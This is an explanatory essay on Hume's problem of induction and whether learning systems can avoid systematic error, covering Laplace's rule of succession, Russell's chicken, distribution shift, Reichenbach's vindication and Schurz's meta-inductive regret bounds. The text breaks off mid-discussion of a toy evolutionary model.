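# The Problem of Induction and Whether Any Learning System Can Avoid Systematic Error

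## What is the problem of induction, and what is a systematic error?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has eaten a certain kind of bread for years expects the next loaf to nourish her. A physicist who has measured some falling bodies states a law about all of them, and a spam filter trained on a million old messages classifies a new one. The problem of induction is what, if anything, justifies this step. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic statement in 1739, when he argued that any argument for the step assumes what it is meant to prove. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him. Machine learning theory has since put the problem in mathematical form, as a question about error. A system that learns from past cases must assume something about how new cases relate to them, and where that assumption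 is false, more data of the same kind may not help.

### Hume's argument

Hume reached the problem through cause and effect in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. People who see a flame expect heat, but nothing in the look of a flame implies heat, since anyone can imagine one without the other. The expectation must come from their experience of always having found the two together. Nine years later, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he made the same point using the example of Adam, who could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him, even with perfect powers of reason.

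But people learn from experience only about the objects and times it has covered. Because bread has always nourished them, they infer that similar-looking bread will nourish them tomorrow, and Hume wanted to know what reasoning connects the two claims. He thought any such reasoning must rely on what philosophers now call the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and that the course of nature, in the words of the *Treatise*, "continues always uniformly the same". He recognised two kinds of argument and examined whether either could support this principle.

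Demonstrative arguments, the kind found in geometry and arithmetic, prove conclusions whose denial is a contradiction, so they cannot prove the uniformity principle, which can be denied without contradiction. Hume asked his readers to conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. They can easily do so, and no demonstration can rule out what a person can clearly conceive.

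That leaves arguments from experience, which Hume called probable. The obvious one is that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore remain uniform. This argument is circular, because it infers unobserved cases from observed ones and so assumes the principle it is meant to support. Bertrand Russell, in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), answered a seemingly cleverer version. Every past day was once in the future, and each turned out to resemble the days before it, so perhaps people do have experience of the future. Russell replied that they have experience of "past futures", while the question is about future ones. He added that the problem does not depend on the future, since a geologist who applies today's laws to rocks that nobody saw form makes the same inference.

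Appealing to hidden powers does not solve the problem either. Someone might argue that bread nourishes because it has a power to nourish, which it will still have tomorrow. Hume answered that the past shows at most that those particular loaves had the power at that time, and that assuming the next loaf has it because it looks the same repeats the disputed inference. His argument also does not depend on people holding a principle as broad as "nature is uniform", which some philosophers doubt they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that one can apply the demonstrative half of the argument directly to the next loaf. The loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction, so no demonstration shows that it will nourish. The charge of circularity needs more careful handling in this version, but it still applies.

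Scholars disagree about how much Hume himself wanted to conclude. The step from "no chain of reasoning leads to the prediction" to "the prediction is unjustified" requires a further premise, that only a chain of reasoning could justify the prediction. The Hume scholars Don Garrett and David Owen deny that he held this premise. They read him as describing a mental process in which custom, the habit that repetition produces, rather than reasoning, carries the mind from flame to heat. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, likewise takes Hume to be explaining what produces the transition. Wu notes that Hume also laid down rules for how people ought to judge causes, which would be odd if he thought all such judgments equally baseless.

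Sources disagree about when readers began to see Hume as a sceptic about induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that readers have mostly seen him that way throughout history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* says that almost nobody did before the twentieth century, and that Hume rarely used the word "induction". The later date seems better supported, since John Maynard Keynes was still complaining in 1921 that John Stuart Mill had never appreciated the force of Hume's attack. The dispute matters little for learning systems, because a psychological account of why people expect the sun to rise doesn't justify building the same expectation into a machine.

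### The problem restated for a machine

A learner is any procedure, in a person or a machine, that turns data into predictions or actions. Suppose the learner is now a computer program instead of a person eating bread, and a bakery wants it to predict from a loaf's age whether the loaf has gone mouldy. Its data come from six loaves that someone has cut open. Those aged 1, 2 and 3 days were good, and those aged 6, 7 and 8 days were mouldy. The program can choose only rules of the form "mouldy from day *c* onwards", where *c* is a whole number. These rules make up its hypothesis class, the set of possible patterns it can choose from. Three of them fit all six loaves (*c* = 4, 5 or 6), and the program picks the middle one, *c* = 5.

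A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one pattern to another when both fit the data. The bakery's program has a mild bias towards the middle value and a much stronger one towards cut-off rules. It can never arrive at a rule on which loaves turn mouldy on day 6 and are good again from day 9, even though that rule fits the six loaves. This is not a defect. The six loaves are consistent with either answer about a four-day-old loaf, so a learner without any bias could not choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a well-known finding in machine learning that learning algorithms work only if they have an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s give this finding an exact form.

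A learner's generalisation error is its average error on cases it was not trained on. Suppose loaves turn on day 4, and one new loaf in ten is exactly four days old. The program, with its cut-off at day 5, misjudges only that tenth of the loaves. Its error on the six loaves it learned from is zero, and its generalisation error is 10 per cent. In these terms, Hume's question is what reason anyone has to expect a low error on new cases from a low error on old ones.

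### Laplace's rule and Russell's chicken

Perhaps a good argument could show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, even if it can't show this for certain. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how such an argument might go. He began with an urn that holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. If both balls are white, this result was certain; if only one is, it had a chance of 1/4. If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5, and the chance of white on a third draw is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

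To get from the urn to the world, he let the unknown chance θ of an event take any value from 0 to 1, with no value favoured beforehand. After *n* successes in *n* trials each value of θ carries a weight of θⁿ, and the probability of another success is the average of θ under those weights:

∫θⁿ⁺¹dθ ÷ ∫θⁿdθ = (n + 1)/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After *s* successes in *n* trials, the same method gives the next trial a (s + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, a formula called the rule of succession. Laplace took recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

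Laplace's rule seems to answer a puzzle raised by Hume, who could not see what reasoning would support a conclusion from a hundred identical instances but not from one. Under the rule, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 2/3 after one success and 101/102 after a hundred successes with no failures.

In Russell's example, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Suppose he feeds it on 100 mornings and kills it on the next. A chicken that reasoned by the rule of succession would by then put the probability of food at (100 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 101/102, or about 99 per cent. Its estimate after ten mornings would have been only 11/12, and it would have risen with each feeding, so the chicken would be most confident of food on the morning it died.

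A single chicken may have reasoned soundly and been unlucky, since it left a chance of 1/102 for something else. Russell himself argued that a man who has met only white swans may reason soundly to the probable conclusion that all swans are white, even though some are black. But if the farm raises 1,000 chickens and kills each one on its 101st morning, bad luck does not explain the result, because under the rule one would expect only about ten deaths on those mornings.

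The chicken's error does not depend on starting with an even spread over all values of θ. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap generalised Laplace's rule to a family of rules, which for two outcomes have the form (s + k)/(n + 2k) for any positive number *k*. Laplace's rule is the case k = 1, and larger values make a learner slower to move away from one half. With k = 10, the chicken's estimated probability of being fed falls to 110/120, about 92 per cent. After 100 feedings in 100 mornings, the estimate is above one half for every *k*, so a chicken using any rule in the family would expect to be fed the next morning.

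All these rules share an assumption that failed here, exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, past and future, makes no difference to their probability. Draws from an urn satisfy it if the ball is put back each time, since white-then-black is as probable as black-then-white. Applied to the chicken, it makes a hundred feedings followed by a killing no more probable than a killing followed by a hundred feedings. Anyone who knew that the man was fattening the bird to kill it would reject that. Laplace knew that his method had such limits. He wrote that if someone changes the coin at every throw, earlier throws shed no light on later ones and it would be absurd to take account of them.

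The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence of cases as exchangeable is in effect treating it as a series of independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance, as from an urn. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls exchangeability a natural formalisation of Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. So probability theory has made the uniformity principle precise without proving it, and one can now ask whether the principle holds at a given farm or bakery.

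A chicken with wider experience would have done better. If it had noticed that older birds disappear at about this age, it could have predicted what would happen on the 101st morning. It would still have been relying on an assumption, but the assumption would have been that chickens are alike rather than that mornings are. Russell made a similar point about the sunrise. Someone who appeals to the laws of motion has far more evidence than someone who only counts sunrises, but faces the same doubt about whether those laws will still hold tomorrow.

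### Random error and systematic error

The 1,000 chickens illustrate the difference between random and systematic error, which applies to every learner. Suppose an urn holds 60 per cent white balls, and a learner estimates that share by drawing *n* balls, returning each one, and counting the whites. The estimate will usually be slightly wrong, with a typical distance from the truth of √(0.6 × 0.4/n), or about 5 percentage points for 100 draws and half a point for 10,000. This random error comes from chance in the draws, and it shrinks as data accumulate because the chance deviations cancel.

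Now suppose the balls are badly mixed and the hand reaches only the upper layer, where 80 per cent are white. The estimate now closes in on 80. The average of its squared error is

0.16/n + 0.04.

The part that contains *n* is again random error. The 0.04 is the square of the gap between 80 and 60 per cent, and it stays the same however many draws there are. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 lowers the total from 0.0416 to 0.040016, so a hundred times as much data removes less than 4 per cent of the error and leaves the learner very sure of a wrong estimate.

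That gap is a systematic error, meaning one that follows from the learner's assumptions (here, that the balls within reach are like the rest) and does not average out as more data of the same kind arrive. A different kind of data, such as one handful from the bottom of the urn, would show that something was wrong. Systematic error can often be corrected with different data or a different assumption, but the learner needs some reason to look for them.

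Close agreement among the data does not rule out systematic error. In a later chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace advised investigators to multiply their observations so that disturbing influences would cancel, and added that results come closer to the truth when the observations vary less. This advice is sound only for random error. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams heavy can give a hundred readings that agree almost perfectly and are all about 50 grams too high.

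The bakery's program can have both problems. With only six loaves, it put the cut-off a day too late, and more loaves would correct that. But suppose all its loaves came from winter, and in July bread goes bad on day 2. A million winter loaves would give the exact winter cut-off but would not reduce the July error. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between the cases a system learns from and those it meets later a distribution shift. The chicken's case was an extreme example, and a longer record would have made its prediction worse, because after 1,000 mornings of food the rule gives a probability of 1001/1002 that food will come the next morning.

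### Three ways to read the question

Whether a learning system can avoid systematic error depends on which cases the question covers, and people who give opposite answers often have different cases in mind.

It may include every possible world, meaning every course of events that involves no contradiction. Hume's point about conceivability makes the prospects of avoiding systematic error look poor in that case. Whether a chicken predicts that the man will feed it or wring its neck on the 101st morning, there is a possible world in which he does the other.

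The question may instead cover only the worlds that fit the learner's assumptions. If the trials are independent draws with a fixed chance, the estimate from the rule of succession approaches that chance, because the added 1 and 2 matter less as *n* grows. Such a guarantee can be valuable, but it depends on the assumptions being true, and after a hundred identical mornings the chicken still cannot know whether they are.

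Finally, one may count errors only on the questions the learner chooses to answer. A weather forecaster who stays silent on the hard days can have an excellent record on the others. Declining to answer is called abstention. A learner that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so a claim of this sort has to report both the error and the answer rate, which is the share of questions answered. Abstention would not have helped Russell's chicken, because the chicken could see no difference between the 101st morning and the hundred before it.

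## Can relying on past regularities be justified?

Most people who first encounter Hume's argument reply that induction works. It has given them sound bridges and correct expectations about bread, and they see no reason to stop using it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought science could do without induction, but most of those who have answered Hume wanted to keep it and tried to defend this reply or a better one.

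### The track record

Hume called it circular to argue from induction's past success to its future success. Whether this defeats the argument depends on the kind of circularity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Braithwaite with distinguishing two kinds in 1953. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is already among its premises, in which case it can't give anyone a reason to believe that conclusion. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The argument from past success is rule-circular, because its only premise is that induction has worked so far, which a sceptic could grant, and it uses induction to infer that induction will keep working.

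James Van Cleve and David Papineau hold that rule-circularity is harmless. Van Cleve argues that people can get justified beliefs from a reliable rule even if they can't show that it is reliable. Small children, for example, learn from memory without any theory of why they should trust it. On this view, induction's track record justifies people in believing that induction is reliable if it is in fact reliable, but not otherwise, and they can't tell from the argument whether it is.

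Defenders of induction also point out that deduction has the same problem. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a Tortoise accepts that p is true and that p implies q, but refuses to conclude q. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, "if p, and p implies q, then q", and the Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. Adding premises won't persuade someone who doesn't already use the rule of inference, so perhaps it is unfair to demand more of induction.

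Wesley Salmon's objection, from 1963, is that the same defence is open to madmen. His counter-inductivist infers, from the fact that most observed As have been B, that the next A will not be. Put one in the place of Russell's chicken. From the second morning on it expects no food, and it is wrong ninety-nine times running. It can answer that its rule has nearly always failed, and that by the rule it should therefore succeed next time. This is rule-circular in exactly the way the inductivist's argument is. (On the 101st morning the counter-inductivist chicken is finally right, for all the good that does it.)

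Papineau accepts the point and replies that the argument is "not supposed to do very much", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It won't persuade a sceptic or a counter-inductivist, but it lets people who already trust induction check that their beliefs about it are consistent. Stathis Psillos and Chrysovalantis Stergiou go a little further in their Internet Encyclopedia article. They treat a basic practice as acceptable until it is shown to be faulty, and think counter-induction is faulty because it has typically led to false conclusions. But past failures count against a rule only for someone who expects them to continue, and a counter-inductivist expects the rule to succeed because it has failed before.

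Papineau's check is somewhat informative, because induction can fail it. Inductivists whose predictions had mostly failed would have to conclude, by their own rule, that their predictions would keep failing. But the check detects only failures that have already happened, so if the chicken had checked its rule on the hundredth morning, it would have found an excellent record.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a more ambitious kind of self-checking in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He concedes that probability theory alone does not settle the matter. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three of them red. If the maker of the urn picked the chance of red at random and it stays fixed, Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. If the urn began with ten red and ten white balls and nobody puts any back, the chance is 7/11, and each red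 ball drawn makes the next one less likely to be red. A mind that was certain the world resembled the second urn would become less confident of the next sunrise with each one it saw. It would also defend its assumptions by citing their past failures, which it would count as evidence that they would work next time.

Yudkowsky responds that people who ask whether to trust their own reasoning have nothing else to examine it with, so they should use all of it and exempt no assumption. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper bearing two sentences, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but there is no plausible account of how the writing came to match the atoms. There is a plausible account of how human expectations came to match the world, because natural selection would have removed creatures that expected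 frequent events to stop happening. People examining their own reasoning should therefore ask how their beliefs came to fit the world, and they might find that some beliefs don't fit it.

This is good advice to anyone who already reasons inductively, but it answers Hume no better than Papineau did. The account of natural selection is itself inferred from past evidence, and it shows at most that certain habits suited the conditions human ancestors lived in. Yudkowsky also offers no test for telling a respectable "reflective loop" from an ordinary circular argument, and leaves the difference to common sense.

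### A separate assumption for each inference

Anyone who appeals to induction's track record assumes that induction is a single practice with a single record. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton doubt this. Hume claimed that all inductive inferences rest on the same assumption, the uniformity principle. They reply that he was entitled to claim only that each inference rests on some assumption. Inferring the first claim from the second is a fallacy, like arguing that because everyone has a mother, some woman is everyone's mother. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald apply this point to machine learning in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). They accept that every induction needs an assumption, though not always the same one.

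The uniformity principle is not very clear. The future resembles the past in some ways and not in others, and the principle doesn't specify which. For example, a man who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason, from that alone, to expect to be under 40 on his next one.

Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts about the subject justify an inductive inference. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of copper can expect the same of every other, because pure samples of a metal melt at the same temperature. An inference from one cheese to all cheeses has the same form but would be bad, because cheeses differ. Hume had also noticed that a single careful experiment can be enough to establish a cause. Norton needs only the facts about metals to explain the copper case, whereas Hume appealed to a broad principle, that like objects in like circumstances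 have like effects, for which he thought people had "millions" of experiments.

If this is right, the justification is a regress rather than a circle. The chemist supports her assumption about copper with evidence about the structure of metals, not with the assumption itself. That evidence rests on other assumptions, which need support in turn. Similarly, a chicken that expects food because it assumes the farmer's habits will last could defend that assumption by watching how other farmers treat their birds, but it must then assume that this farmer is like the others.

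The Stanford Encyclopedia describes widely differing views on whether the regress matters. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly and the problem of induction dissolves. Okasha says only that infinite regresses are perhaps "less bad than vicious circles after all". Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn think the sceptical conclusion follows just as well from a regress as from a circle. Even Sober, who diagnosed Hume's fallacy, thought the conclusion was substantially unchanged.

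The sceptics seem to have the better philosophical case, since a chain of assumptions that each depend on the next for support never justifies any of them. The local view still helps in practice. Nobody can test whether nature is uniform, but a baker can find out in two weeks whether her bread keeps as long in July as in winter. She will stop testing at some point, but she can at least name the assumptions she has left untested.

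The escape from circularity is also incomplete, because it requires that inductive inferences share no *rule*, which is a stronger claim than that they share no assumption. Okasha offered Bayesian updating as a model of learning without inductive rules. But everyone who updates in this way uses one rule, conditionalisation, which sets the new probability of a hypothesis to its old probability given the evidence. Peter Achinstein, Thomas Kelly and John Worrall have also doubted whether Norton's theory avoids general rules. Learning programs illustrate the difficulty, because the same program can run on data about loaves or about spam, and only the hypothesis class and the data change. A local justification for a machine's predictions therefore has to cover the program as well as the assumptions somebody has made about the subject.

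### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach thought Hume's argument was unanswerable, but in 1938 he argued that people still have a reason to use induction. It is the kind of reason a doctor has to operate when she doesn't know whether the operation will save the patient but knows that nothing else can. Philosophers call his argument a vindication, to distinguish it from a proof that induction will succeed.

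Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding limiting frequencies. The limiting frequency of an event is the value that its share of the cases approaches as the number of cases grows without end. His inductive rule, often called the straight rule, is to bet that this value is close to the share observed so far. After three heads in eight tosses, for example, one bets that the limiting frequency of heads is close to 3/8. If the frequency has a limit, then by definition the observed share will eventually come within any given margin of it and stay there. If it has no limit, no method can find one. So if any method can find the limit, the straight rule will. The argument does not assume that nature is uniform.

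The argument works equally well for many other rules. Any rule that adds to the straight rule's estimate, s/n, a correction that shrinks to zero will converge to every limit the straight rule does. Laplace's estimate, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is one example. The Internet Encyclopedia gives another, with the correction (1 − 2f)/n, where f is the observed share. After a single toss that lands heads, the straight rule estimates the frequency of heads as 1 and this rival estimates it as 0. After eight tosses with three heads, the estimates are 0.375 and 0.406. Even a rule that gives an estimate of zero for the first million cases, whatever happens, and then follows the straight rule will converge to the same limits.

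Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred his own rule because it was the simplest to handle and, he thought, carried the least risk. But by simplicity he meant convenience, which he agreed has no bearing on truth. Franz Huber has replied on his behalf that all the convergent rules serve the same end, so one may pick any of them, as a logician may pick any of several equivalent systems of deductive rules. The comparison is imperfect because equivalent systems of logic allow the same inferences, whereas the convergent rules give different predictions for the next toss.

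Laurence BonJour and Salmon raised the same worry about time. People always act on predictions made after a finite number of observations, and long-run convergence doesn't limit how inaccurate a rule can be at that point. Reichenbach's defenders answer that long-run success is still a minimum requirement, like logical consistency. They may be right, but the million-zeros rule also meets this requirement, so the requirement doesn't help anyone choose a rule.

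Reichenbach compared the inductivist to a man who wants to fish in unexplored waters and might as well cast his net, because otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. Marc Lange objects that this assumes the man loses nothing by casting it. Someone who wonders whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom because the last ten were harmless can go without it and lose little. Whether she should eat it depends on the stakes and on the odds that it is harmless, which Hume said nobody could establish.

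Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), considers the most damaging objection to be that a sequence can be easy to predict even if it has no limiting frequency. For example, one white ball might be followed by two black, four white, eight black, and so on, doubling each time. The share of white balls would swing between about two thirds and one third forever, so the straight rule would never settle on an estimate, even though the next colour would be easy to predict.

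Reichenbach considered a version of this with a clairvoyant who foresees every event. He replied that the clairvoyant's rate of success would have a limit, so an inductivist who tracked the clairvoyant's predictions would learn to trust them. Brian Skyrms later distinguished two levels of induction that this reply conflates. Object-induction applies the inductive rule to events, and meta-induction applies it to the track records of prediction methods. Reichenbach had shown that meta-induction can recognise a successful clairvoyant, but this does not make object-induction as good as the clairvoyant at predicting events.

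### Following whatever has worked best

Schurz based his whole strategy on the second level. In papers from 2008 on, and in the book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he proposed that someone who cannot know which method of prediction will work should track how well every available method has done and rely on each in proportion to its success. The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

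Suppose that in every round, each of N methods gives a forecast between 0 and 1. The learner sees these forecasts and gives its own, and then the outcome arrives. Each forecast has a loss between 0 and 1, for example its distance from the outcome. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the lowest total loss among the N methods. There are no assumptions about the outcomes, so they may follow a law, or an adversary who knows exactly how the learner works may choose them.

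Against such an enemy it is a mistake simply to copy the current leader. In fact any learner that must answer with a flat 0 or 1 is in trouble. The enemy picks the opposite each time, so that the learner loses all 1,000 of 1,000 rounds, while one of the two methods "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least 500 times. The remedy is to hedge, and a weighted-average forecaster does it like this:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
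2. Forecast the average of the methods' forecasts, counting each in proportion to its weight.
3. When the outcome is in, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number that sets how fast weights fall.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose Russell's chicken combines two methods, one that always forecasts food with probability 1 and one that always forecasts it with probability 0, and that η = ln 2, so that a full unit of loss halves a method's weight. The chicken's first forecast is 1/2. After one feeding the weights are 1 and 1/2, and the forecast is 2/3. The forecast rises to 4/5 after two feedings and 1024/1025 after ten. If the chicken is fed every morning for a hundred mornings, it loses about 1.26 units. The better method loses nothing, so the chicken's regret is also about 1.26.

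A general limit on regret follows from keeping track of the sum of all the weights. It starts at N. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best method alone, which is e^(−ηL*) if that method's total loss is L*. In each round, meanwhile, the sum shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the forecaster's own loss in that round. (This uses a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, due to Wassily Hoeffding. It also requires a convex loss, which means that an averaged forecast never does worse than the average of the losses of the forecasts that went into it. Distance from the outcome satisfies this.) If the forecaster's losses add up to L, then

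e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and there it equals

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most √(500 × 2.303), or about 34 units, which is 0.034 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, the limit falls to 0.0034 per round. The limit on total regret rises very slowly with the number of methods. With 1,000 methods over 1,000 rounds, the regret is still at most 59 units.

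Choosing η this way requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, give the version that Schurz relies on, in which η shrinks as the rounds go by. Its regret per round after n rounds is at most 1.78 × √(ln N / n) for every n, or about 0.085 for ten methods and 1,000 rounds. For some ways of scoring forecasts, such as squared error, Sterkenburg cites stronger results that cap total regret at a fixed amount, however many rounds are played.

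All these results limit only the difference between the forecaster's loss and the best method's loss, and both losses may be large. If the best of the ten methods loses 480 units in 1,000 rounds, the forecaster may lose 514, and someone who said "one half" every time would have done better on yes-or-no outcomes. In Schurz's terms the forecaster is optimal, meaning that it does about as well as the best available method, even if that method does badly. He doesn't claim that it is reliable, which would mean low error in every situation under consideration. Schurz therefore doesn't refute Hume's argument about reliability.

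The chicken example shows that a forecaster can keep its regret guarantee and still be badly wrong. On the 101st morning, the chicken forecasts food with near certainty, as does the better of its two methods. Both lose a full unit, so the regret stays at 1.26 and the guarantee holds even though the chicken dies. If a third method that forecasts food for a hundred mornings and none on the next were added, its record up to that point would be identical to that of the method that always forecasts food. The two would have equal weight, and the chicken's forecast would be 1/2. This forecast is better, but only because someone included the third method in the pool.

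Spelda and Stritecky think optimality is all anyone can honestly claim for a machine-learning model in a new setting. Good results on held-out test data are no evidence that the distribution won't shift later, and any argument that it won't is another induction. They propose comparing candidate training methods by their successes and failures across past settings. But a forecaster can update its weights only if it receives the outcomes. When researchers use a model to reconstruct something nobody can observe directly, for instance in astrophysics, there may be no outcomes to score. Spelda and Stritecky think such uses should make people more modest about what they can know.

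### From the meta-method to ordinary induction

Schurz wanted to justify induction itself, which a method for combining forecasts does not yet do, so he added a second step. Object-induction has historically done better than its rivals. Under meta-induction, people should favour what has done best, which at present means object-induction. He argues that this is not circular, because the justification for meta-induction is mathematical and doesn't depend on any past success.

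Sterkenburg concludes that this comes remarkably close to an actual justification, with two qualifications. He avoids the question of what exactly object-induction is by identifying it with scientific method, which competes with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. His first qualification is that science must have done much better than these rivals. A weighted average agrees with one method only when that method has nearly all the weight. In the example with ten methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136. A method that leads each of its nine rivals by 10 units then has only 30 per cent of the weight, and it needs a lead of about 50 units to have 99 per cent. Science has probably beaten astrology by such a margin, but it is less clear that any one sensible forecasting method has beaten the other sensible ones by as much.

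The other, more fundamental qualification is that the guarantee applies to the meta-method, not to object-induction itself. If object-induction began to fail tomorrow and some other method did well, the weighted-average forecaster would gradually shift to that method, while a person committed to object-induction would keep using it. So the theorem gives people a reason to accept object-induction's current predictions, but not to adopt it as a policy.

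Schurz replied to a volume of criticism in *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), and in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) he addresses Sterkenburg's challenge directly. A justification that holds only for now would cover the next loaf but not the claim that all bread of this kind nourishes, so Schurz develops a further meta-inductive method meant to cover such general claims. Others think even the modest conclusion is too strong. Sterkenburg allowed that the argument supports object-induction for the next step, but Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, denies that it supports applying object-induction at all. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (2025) grants Schurz's theorem for the sake of argument but still finds serious obstacles in the second step. David Wolpert has used his no-free-lunch theorems to attack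 meta-induction.

Sterkenburg's objection looks correct, but it should trouble a learner less than it troubles a philosopher, because a learner can use the meta-method directly and doesn't need to transfer its justification to anything else. The learner still has no assurance beyond the next round. This matters to an engineer who has to decide today whether a bridge will stand for a century, since she can't reweight her methods after she has built it.

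Schurz's second step also treats the past success of induction as an unexplained fact. Igor Douven observed that meta-induction can't explain this success and offered an explanation based on computer simulations of how inductive practices develop in societies and through evolution. Sterkenburg (2021), in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, replies that the simulations assume an environment suited to induction. Hume said nobody could show that the world is such an environment without assuming it.

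### Pools that keep growing

The guarantee compares the learner with a fixed list of methods, and it weakens as the list gets longer. A list with one method for every possible sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes has 2^1000 members, one of which is sure to predict every outcome correctly. The natural logarithm of 2^1000 is about 693, so the limit on regret is √(500 × 693), or about 589 units. Always predicting "one half" would lose only 500. With infinitely many methods and equal starting weights, the formula gives no limit.

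Eckhart Arnold raised the problem of infinite pools of methods in 2010. Sterkenburg raised a related problem in *The Pool of Strategies*, a companion paper from 2019, arguing that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. Scientists keep inventing methods, so a guarantee that covers only existing methods is of little use to them. Schurz restricts his claim to methods the agent can access, and a finite agent can consult only finitely many. Critics consider this appeal to bounded cognition a weak point in the first step of Schurz's argument.

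The mathematics allows the number of methods to grow to some extent. The forecaster can treat a new method as if its predictions had matched the forecaster's own until the day it joined. The same limit then applies to the forecaster's regret against that method since that day, with N counting every method that ever joins. The regret per round still shrinks towards zero if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. But a new method's record has to start when it joins, because anyone can devise a method today that would have predicted every past outcome perfectly.

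A forecaster can also handle an infinite pool of methods, provided the methods start with unequal weights that add up to 1. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −ln p. The forecaster's total loss then exceeds that of any given method by at most ln(1/w), where w is the method's starting weight. For a method that starts with a millionth of the weight, the difference is at most 13.8, however long the forecasting continues. Universal predictors, which pool every method of a very broad kind, also rely on such weights. But someone must set the starting weights before any method has a record, and so must prefer some patterns to others without evidence. This preference is an inductive bias, and past success cannot justify it because there is none when the weights are set.

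## Can an agent act without induction?

A person who is convinced by Hume's argument and tries to stop making predictions must still either eat the next loaf of bread or leave it, even if she suspends judgment about whether it will nourish her.

### Choice and expectation

An agent that chooses actions by their results has to estimate those results beforehand. In the standard formal treatment, it lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given that action, adds these up, and takes the action with the largest total. All of those probabilities concern cases the agent has not observed, and most concern cases it never will, because it carries out only one of the actions.

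Doing nothing also relies on induction. Someone who refuses an unfamiliar mushroom expects missing a meal to be harmless, because it has been harmless before. If she were starving, refusing the mushroom would be as much of a gamble as eating it. Even Popper, who rejected induction, accepted that agents need expectations. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) quotes him as writing that "every action presupposes a set of expectations".

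An agent could avoid forecasting, and so act without induction, by tossing a coin to choose between its options, but its actions would then have no connection with what it wanted. A person who chose this way between leaving by the door and leaving by a fourth-floor window would soon be badly hurt or killed. So an agent needs induction to act toward a result, though not simply to move.

Hume thought people couldn't give up induction, and he never suggested that they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that someone who has often seen flame and heat together can't help expecting heat from a flame, just as they can't help feeling love towards a benefactor. He called the fit between such habits and the course of nature a kind of "pre-established harmony", and suggested that instinct might make fewer mistakes here than reason, which is slow. This explains how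 people can act without an answer to his problem, but a machine has only the habits that somebody builds into it or its training produces.

### Thermostats and reflexes

A simple thermostat can keep a room warm without storing data or forecasting anything, but it relies on its designer's induction. As the room cools, a metal strip bends, and at 19 degrees it closes a switch that turns on the heating. The designer had already generalised, from the behaviour of metals and boilers, that the strip would go on bending and the boiler would go on heating. If an electrician wires the same thermostat to an air conditioner, it will make a cold room colder for as long as it has power.

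Animals with fixed reflexes got them from natural selection rather than from a designer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a toy model of this process. The possible inputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and each creature in an infinite population has a fixed response to each input, also a number from 0 to 18. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures whose response equals that input survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond correctly to those three. Whether they will do well on a new input depends on the initial population. If it contained every possible set of responses in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will get the new input right, which is no better than chance.

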